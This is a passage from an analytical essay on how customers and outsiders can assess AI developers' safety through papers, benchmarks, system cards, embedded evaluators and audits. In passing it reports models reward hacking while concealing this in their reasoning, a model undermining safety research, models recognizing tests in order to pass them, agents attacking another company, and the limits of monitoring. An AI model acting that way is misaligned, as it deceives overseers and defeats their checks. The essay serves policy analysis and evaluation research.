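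The theory also assumes that readers can verify the evidence. When researchers release their code and experiment on openly available models, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work. A system card mostly reports experiments on a model that outsiders cannot run in the same way. Sometimes the developer has tested a slightly different model from the one it sells. In the system card for its reasoning model o1, OpenAI warned that it had tested a near-final version and described the results as a lower bound on the risk, since further prompting or training might bring out more dangerous abilities.

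Careful developers sometimes have good reasons not to publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list several in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*: a paper may help competitors, inform foreign governments, show attackers how to defeat a safeguard, or take too long to write. They regard work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, as relatively unproblematic to publish. Some work on resisting attacks is safer to withhold. A developer's silence about interpretability should therefore count against it more than silence about its defenses. But a careless developer can give the same reasons for not publishing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

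### What a paper proves about its author

A good alignment paper is strong evidence that a developer employs skilled researchers and gives them time and computing power. It is much weaker evidence about the product, because readers usually cannot tell whether the developer used the paper's method in the model it sells.

Some research does concern the product directly. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team asked which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant properties. The team took a version of Gemini that had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and applied supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples of good answers, using the same data mixture as for Gemini itself. These two stages together seemed to account for most of the safety-relevant properties. Reinforcement learning,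 a later stage that rewards the model for good results, seemed to matter less. The team had expected otherwise and said the finding would inform its future safety work, but cautioned that it might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

That is better evidence about Gemini than a paper on a small laboratory model would be, but it is harder to check because outsiders have neither the half-trained model nor the data. The more closely research relates to a product, the harder it will often be for outsiders to repeat.

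The number of safety papers a developer publishes is hard to interpret because it depends on which topics are included. In a report on its responsible AI work, Google (2025) cited more than 300 research papers on "AI responsibility and safety topics". Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, published between January 2022 and July 2024. The two counts cover different periods and use different methods, but much of the gap probably arises because "responsibility" is such a broad category.

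Delaney and colleagues also sorted the 80 papers by subject. The largest group, 31 papers, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training. Another 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, 10 on keeping models reliable under unusual inputs and 9 on testing for dangerous abilities. Only one paper built a "model organism of misalignment", a model deliberately made to misbehave so that researchers can test safety methods on it. None dealt with control, or ways to limit the damage a model can do even if it does not share its developer's aims.

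The large share of safety research devoted to human feedback makes that research harder to read as a signal of a developer's commitment to safety. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, as a safety technique. But it also makes chatbots more helpful, so even a developer with no interest in safety would want it. Publishing such research therefore doesn't distinguish developers who care about safety from those who don't, just as education in Spence's model doesn't distinguish workers by ability if it is so productive that all of them would get it. Work on model organisms does less to increase sales, so it would be a stronger signal.

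Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in companies' incentives to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or designs that are safe from the outset. They left control off that list, although they had found no papers on it. By October 2026, Google was describing its control measures in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied its newest model. As models do more work on their own, control is becoming useful to any developer, which makes it more common and less informative as a signal.

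Recruiting weakens the signal in the same way. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract talented staff as well as customers. If publishing costs 10 per sale and the people it attracts are worth 12, both types of developer will publish, whatever buyers think of the papers.

One drawback of publishing a method, that it helps rivals, may be greater for careless developers. A careless developer only loses by helping rivals, while one that worries about accidents anywhere in the industry also gains something when a rival copies its safeguards. The second developer therefore loses less overall by publishing, as Spence's condition requires. How much this matters depends on how valuable the method is to rivals, which customers are poorly placed to judge.

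A paper stays published after the developer's priorities change. It remains good evidence of what the team could do the year it was published, even if the company has since moved the team to product work.

### When a safety score measures general ability

Developers often back their claims with scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores measure anything beyond how capable a model is. Their definition of "safetywashing" includes passing off capability gains as progress on safety.

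They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ

where *B*ᵢⱼ is the standardized score of model *i* on test *j* and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. They did the same with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could estimate it.

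| Alignment benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model's ratings of answers to 80 multi-part questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. By that standard, MT-Bench measured general ability about as well as the tests designed to measure it. A developer could raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work.

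The result is less damning than it may sound. Both benchmarks measure whether people, or a model imitating their judgments, like the answers, which many alignment researchers would not call alignment. The models also ranged from tiny to very large. A benchmark that mostly tracks size across such a range could still show which of two developers with similarly sized models had taken more care. Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. They advise that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would help a customer see which scores a careless developer could have achieved by using more computing power.

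Those models are long out of date, and developers have since added tests that a more capable model can do worse on. A newer problem with benchmarks is that a model may notice it is being tested and deliberately underperform to look safe, which would make a good score weak evidence of safety. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model does this.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card

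*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how much an outsider can learn from a system card. It compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers assessed the documents but did not test the models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released only Fable 5 to the general public.

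Outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in the card, because some depended on Anthropic's internal test software or private evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that paying customers cannot select. Simula found similar practices across the industry. It credited Anthropic with publishing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores too well. But it found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, so a developer can evidently drop such disclosures from one card to the next.

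Simula's most serious criticism was that the card gave setbacks little prominence under a reassuring headline. The card included a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to study its behavior. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

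Both statements can be true, because a rare behavior may still be rare after becoming seven times as common, and an overall score can stay level while one component gets much worse. But customers who read only the announcement would have missed the setback most relevant to safety they cannot observe. Simula found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so reading OpenAI's announcement instead would not have helped much.

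Simula also objected to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic had apparently already replaced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes in a changelog dated June 11, two days after the card first appeared, that an earlier version described the initial safeguards on frontier language-model development. In a fuller copy of the changelog, Anthropic explains that the new safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model and no longer differs in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards.

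Even these more open safeguards made the model harder to check. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search separate log entries to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Evaluators who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to count it as a failure.

The episode counts partly in favor of system cards. Simula learned about the setbacks from Anthropic's own document, and a developer determined to hide them would have written it differently. But finding them took a team of specialists, and few customers will hire one.

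### When a developer publishes bad news

People tend to believe an admission that hurts the person making it, since nobody has much reason to invent one. Google made such an admission in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google described a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, the model increasingly found ways to score well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking), and it didn't mention doing so.

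During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks themselves also became about 26% more common, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grading process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

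There is little reason to doubt Google's admission, but it may not show that Google is careful, because an admission reveals both that a developer is candid and that something went wrong in its training. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of such a problem and publishes half of the cases, while a careless one has a 30% chance and publishes one case in ten. Buyers will then see an admission from 5% of careful developers and 3% of careless ones. If buyers initially thought the two types equally likely, an admission should raise their estimate that the developer is careful to 62.5%. If careless developers published one case in five, that estimate would instead fall to about 45%, below the initial 50%, and the admission would hurt the developer that made it.

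Google risked fairly little by making this admission. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so no customer had bought the result. Publishing it also reflected well on Google, because it gave other developers a useful warning about training on a model's reasoning. A company choosing which of its bad results to publish might well choose this one, and outsiders cannot know what other bad results Google had, if any.

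The analysis behind the admission is better evidence of care than the admission itself. To produce those figures, Google needed records of the model's reasoning, a way to detect hacks that the model did not mention, and a similar run for comparison. A developer that never looked for such hacks could not have reported them. The analysis therefore gives customers evidence about internal monitoring that they otherwise can't see, although they still have to trust Google's figures.

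In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was selling these models, so the change was more damaging to publish than an account of a small experiment. But the incidents were already known, and leaving the rating unchanged would have invited questions, much as in the unraveling argument. Google could have kept quiet about its training run without consequence, because nobody outside the company knew about it.

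## Testing access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator with access to Google's records might have learned about its training run even if Google had kept quiet. For several years developers have let some outsiders examine models before release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and announced that evaluators would work inside their companies. How much a customer can learn from this depends on what the evaluators may look at, how long they have and what they may publish.

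### What testers receive before a release

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. So do METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed all four among its testers. It had given the testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates.

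OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which each team uses its own methods to study a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory experiments. Apollo Research's list of its work, *Scheming research*, includes a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release checkpoints.

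Testers do not always get enough time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with the earlier o1, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A hurried tester tends to underestimate what a model can do, which makes a dangerous model look safer. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

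OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI largely free to choose what to include. A customer who reads a card cannot tell whether OpenAI left out any findings.

METR has had more freedom in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and it publishes those reviews itself. For its 2025 review, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In these reviews, METR assesses Anthropic's argument that its models are safe as well as the models themselves.

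### When access costs a careless developer more

Letting testers in takes about the same staff time and computing power for careful and careless developers, but careless ones can expect to lose more from bad reports. As with the testing promise, suppose that a published serious fault costs a developer 100 per sale, that a careful developer has such a fault 10% of the time and a careless one 50%, and that buyers pay 40 more for a model that outsiders have tested. If testers find a share *f* of serious faults, and a share *p* of what they find reaches the public, a careless developer expects to lose 50 × *f* × *p* per sale. It will avoid testers only if that loss is at least 40, so *f* × *p* has to be at least 80%.

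| Faults that testers find | Findings that reach the public | Careful developer's expected loss | Careless developer's expected loss | Does the careless developer invite testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 50 | No |
| 90% | 90% | 8.1 | 40.5 | No |
| 90% | 50% | 4.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 90% | 2.7 | 13.5 | Yes |

In the last two rows, both types of developer invite testers, so buyers can't tell them apart by the invitation, but the testers' report still has some value. If buyers start out thinking the two types are equally likely, a report that finds no serious faults should raise their estimate that the developer is careful to about 55% in the third row. Even if both types took part and testers found and published every serious fault, a clean report would raise the estimate only to 64%, because half of careless developers have no serious fault to find.

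A developer that can withdraw before publication faces hardly any risk. In early 2026 METR ran a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a good deal of non-public information about how it used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, for which the companies approved the non-public details. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the exercise, adds that any company could have left silently at any point and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. Those that remained saw a draft about a week before publication but could not block it.

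Under these rules a careless developer risked little by joining, since it could leave after seeing its private report. Staying to the end was riskier, so the naming of four developers in the public report is some evidence that they were careful. Readers can learn almost nothing from another developer's absence, because they cannot tell whether it left or METR never approached it.

### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

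Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model, for example on whether monitoring covers every use. And models may recognize that they are being tested.

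The second reason matters most for safety that customers and investors cannot see. Testing a finished model reveals a lot about the model, some of which a large customer with skilled staff could discover itself, but little about who watches the company's internal systems or what managers do when an alarm goes off. Apollo Research also points to an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that the problem arose too early in development for testing of the final checkpoint to have caught it.

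In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators embedded in the company "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Once every large developer has evaluators, having them no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, so customers have to compare the terms of access.

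### How the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI compare

Anthropic has given a six-member METR team employee-like access, including company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic announced the arrangement in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

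OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gave each group a narrower task.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risk | A separate agreed task for each assessor |
| Staff and time | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
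| Redaction | Anthropic can redact sensitive information; METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how these affect their conclusions |
| Delay | METR published one week after finishing its first assessment | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Payment | None to METR, which received free use of models | None to Transluce, whose computing costs OpenAI covers |
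| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic can withdraw the access | The pilots expire, and OpenAI decides on further access |

At OpenAI, Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the program as a whole but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

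Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers of its final report will be able to see what Transluce could not examine, which is seldom possible with a system card.

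Outside evaluators also face limits on talking to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who thinks only two of the four assessors can talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage a worried engineer. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

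By December 4 the dispute had grown worse. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo Research's view that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot to "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought the evaluators might be unable to reach a definite finding. In terms of the earlier example, *f* may be low even if the final report is candid.

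A narrow scope can be justified. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer, since a broad review of a company may produce only general impressions. But the evaluators need enough evidence to settle the claim. Evidence from one part of one model's training cannot establish Apollo Research's third claim at OpenAI, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

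Broad access can also fail if too few people use it. METR's first assessment under high access at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It covered only how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team of that size could hardly have examined the company's security and release decisions as well.

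Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

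The right to disclose a redaction is very valuable because it lets buyers know that evidence is missing and that somebody outside Anthropic has seen it. They still have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence. Anthropic's reason for redacting is at least plausible for evidence about the speed of its research.

OpenAI's terms allow Apollo Research to publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells the evaluators that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and the logs they can see do not cover that weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, the evaluators may report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer told them.

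Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo Research regards internal use as the source of some of the worst risks. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. These will better inform the company's overseers and may well make the company safer, but customers and investors cannot see them.

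Developers have a fair reason to want a delay before evaluators publish their findings. If an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, the developer should have time to fix it before attackers read the report. But models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so a report held back for three months may describe a model that customers have already stopped using. A delay that ends when the developer has fixed the fault, or after a fixed number of weeks, would protect users without letting the developer control when bad news comes out.

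Two outside evaluators, METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI, take no money from the developer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. He also argues that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

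Gyges is right about authority, but Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so customers would notice if it revoked access and would wonder what METR had found. This constrains Anthropic more than METR's earlier exercise constrained its participants, who could leave silently. OpenAI can let an arrangement lapse with less embarrassment because its pilots have end dates. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Either developer could also keep an arrangement in place and quietly reduce what evaluators see, which is why the evaluators' right to complain publicly matters so much.

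### Reports that developers would not have written

The best evidence that evaluators can publish bad news is that they have done so. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests no longer measured its limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

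METR's next review was milder but still inconvenient for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With OpenAI's consent, METR published a report in October 2026 on gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

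These reports make later favorable findings more believable, because they give readers some reason to think METR would have published unfavorable ones. Readers still can't tell from them how many findings the developers kept out. The reports also expose developers that cooperate to criticism that a rival can avoid by refusing access. If customers penalize developers for the criticism without giving them credit for the access, careful developers will have less reason to let evaluators in.

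Some researchers doubt that evaluators can verify much yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She would prefer the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Her objection applies to Anthropic's redactions. Accountants who check confidential accounts apply rules that other accountants know, but METR has no such rules for deciding how fast AI research is accelerating, so two careful teams could interpret the same hidden evidence differently. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

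### When a model recognizes the test

Even under better access terms, a test of a model's behavior assumes that the model will act the same way outside the test. That assumption can fail if the model notices clues that it is being tested, such as a suspiciously convenient tool in an invented workplace or a simulated colleague whose replies look fake. The model could then behave well during the test and differently later, and the developer and the tester could both publish a favorable result in good faith and be wrong.

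OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In o3 and newer models, it found that reasoning about the situation, such as how someone might be grading the task, increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve their capabilities. Because this happened without anyone training the models to recognize tests, the problem may grow as models improve, even at a developer that tries to avoid it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that models can increasingly favor what a grader wants over what the user asked for as this training progresses.

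A test can become much less informative when the model identifies it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it does not identify as tests, and in none of the tasks it does. Testers run it through 100 scenarios.

| Scenarios that the model recognizes as tests | Scenarios that can reveal anything | Chance of an entirely clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13% |
| 50 | 50 | 36% |
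| 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

A model that recognizes nine scenarios in ten will therefore probably pass, even though it misbehaves as often as before in real work. In the earlier example, *f* falls sharply for both careful and careless developers, so a careless developer can invite testers at little risk. Using ten times as many scenarios would restore the test's power only if the model still failed to recognize one in ten.

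Testers can try to build more realistic scenarios, for example by copying a real office's tools and data. Embedded evaluators can also examine records of the model's actual work inside the company. A model has less reason to mistake real work for a test, although it may still guess that somebody is watching. Outsiders would find it hard to get these records any other way, and the records are the strongest technical argument for the kind of access Amodei and Altman promised.

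Access to the model's raw reasoning also helps, as long as the model writes down when it suspects a test. If testers can see that it recognized 90 of the 100 scenarios as tests, they can discard those and report ten clean results, which rule out only misbehavior rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. If the model recognizes the same 90 scenarios but doesn't write that down, the testers will count all 100 and believe they have ruled out any rate above 3%.

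## External audits and who pays the auditor

Even a test that no model could recognize as a test would cover only the model, and much of the safety work that customers cannot see happens elsewhere in the company. In an external audit, a third party uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and practices. A tester might ask whether a model will help someone break into a bank. An auditor can also ask whether the developer ran that test on the version it sells, whether a sales manager could overrule the result, and who would notice if an employee copied the model's weights.

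The attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face illustrates the difference. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. According to the report, executives wanted to speed up testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor who could read the company's emails and interview its staff might have found this out, but a tester with access only to the finished model could not have.

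### Auditing the company as a whole

The fullest proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and co-authors. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor correctly assesses the part of a company it examined but reaches a wrong conclusion about the company as a whole.

They describe four ways this can happen. A developer may have one well-guarded flagship model and a dozen internal ones with broader permissions, so an auditor who looks only at the flagship misses most of the risk. An engineer may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, which changes the system's behavior without changing its weights. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but complete it for a program that splits the task into steps that look harmless. And a company may protect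 its public service well but leave the servers that hold its weights exposed.

They therefore want auditors to examine a developer's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware matters because a large amount of unaccounted-for computing power may have gone into a training run the auditors don't know about.

An external audit needs more than documents. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In his experience, an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, since nobody else can judge that role's work. Few organizations could assemble such a team today.

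Because audits go out of date, Brundage and his co-authors propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, like governance, once or twice a year, conduct further reviews after each major release or incident, and monitor the live service's behavior automatically. This would make it harder for a developer to keep a certificate it no longer deserved, but nobody has yet settled how large a change should make a certificate lapse.

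### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can justify very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company tells it | Feasible, with early pilots done | $300,000–600,000 |
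| 2, moderate | Months; logs, decision records, interviews across the company | That the areas it sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
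| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor could notice a glaring inconsistency between two company documents, but could not tell whether staff practice matches the documents. Brundage et al. count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

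A level 2 auditor repeats some of the developer's tests to see whether it gets the reported results. It compares release records with the release policy, asks people in several departments how decisions are really made, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. These checks can catch sloppiness and selective reporting but would probably miss a hidden training run.

Only the two highest levels deal with deliberate deception, and they depend on tools that are not ready, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing power. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as verifying a US-China agreement. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for every developer near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. METR's recent work inside Anthropic, which drew on interviews and internal evidence, comes close to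 level 2 in depth, but it covered a single question, and level 2 is supposed to cover company practices more broadly.

### Audits as a remedy for adverse selection

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits could counter adverse selection by letting buyers see which developers are careful. Banks, for example, could all rely on the same audit report instead of each needing its own team of AI specialists.

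The fee alone would not deter a careless developer, since a $1 million level 2 audit would cost a company with $10 billion in yearly sales only 0.01% of its revenue. As with outside testing, the deterrent is the risk of a bad report, which depends on how thoroughly the auditors investigate.

Suppose 95% of careful developers pass an audit at either of the first two levels. At level 1, where good paperwork helps a lot, 80% of careless developers also pass. At level 2, they would have to fake decision records and coach their staff, and only 30% pass. If a buyer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, a pass should raise the buyer's estimate that it is careful to 54% at level 1 and 76% at level 2. These pass rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones, but a buyer who hears that a developer "passed an audit" still needs to know the audit's level.

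Brundage and his co-authors also want nearly all developers to take part in audits. If only some do, the responsible ones bear the costs, and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

### Why a certificate can carry little information

An auditor can know a great deal about its clients and choose to reveal almost none of it. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that learn what sellers know about their own quality and then decide what to tell buyers. He showed that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still collect a large share of the gains from trade.

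The five developers from the disclosure example show how this can happen. Suppose informed buyers would value their services at 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, but only one auditor can establish which is which. The auditor announces that it will certify any developer that pays 19. If buyers assume that a developer without a certificate is the worst one, all five will pay. Because all five are certified, buyers still can't tell them apart and value each service at the average, 80. Each developer keeps 61, just above the 60 it would get by refusing, and the auditor collects 95.

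An auditor that published exact values would earn less than half as much. Its best fee would be about 15, which only the top three developers would pay, for a total of about 45. The developer worth 70 would not pay, because it would keep 55 with a published grade and could get 65 by staying silent. The uninformative certificate earns more because mediocre developers will pay for it too. All five developers would be better off without the auditor, since they would sell at 80 and pay no fee, but none of them gains by being the only one to refuse.

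In Lizzeri's result, the auditor applies only a minimal standard. If a service were so dangerous that buyers would not take it for free, the auditor would refuse to certify it, to protect the value of its certificate. Buyers can therefore infer from a certificate that a service is not among the worst, but not how safe it is compared with others that passed.

Quality is fixed in this example, but AI developers can change theirs. *Opacity and honest certification*, a 2013 working paper, points out that when sellers choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier has to reveal something, because otherwise sellers have no reason to invest. If the auditor certified every developer that paid, all five would eventually drop their safety work, buyers would notice that certified services were no better than others, and the auditor could no longer charge for the certificate. This argument makes the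 bleak result less likely where buyers do eventually notice, though that could take years when they cannot observe safety.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. A rival auditor could offer the best developer an exact grade for 30. That developer would keep 70 instead of 61. The average value of the others would then fall, so the next best would want a grade too.

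### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Competition helps in Lizzeri's model because certifiers truthfully report whatever they promised to reveal. Real auditors make mistakes, and a developer that can choose among them can exploit those mistakes even if every auditor is honest.

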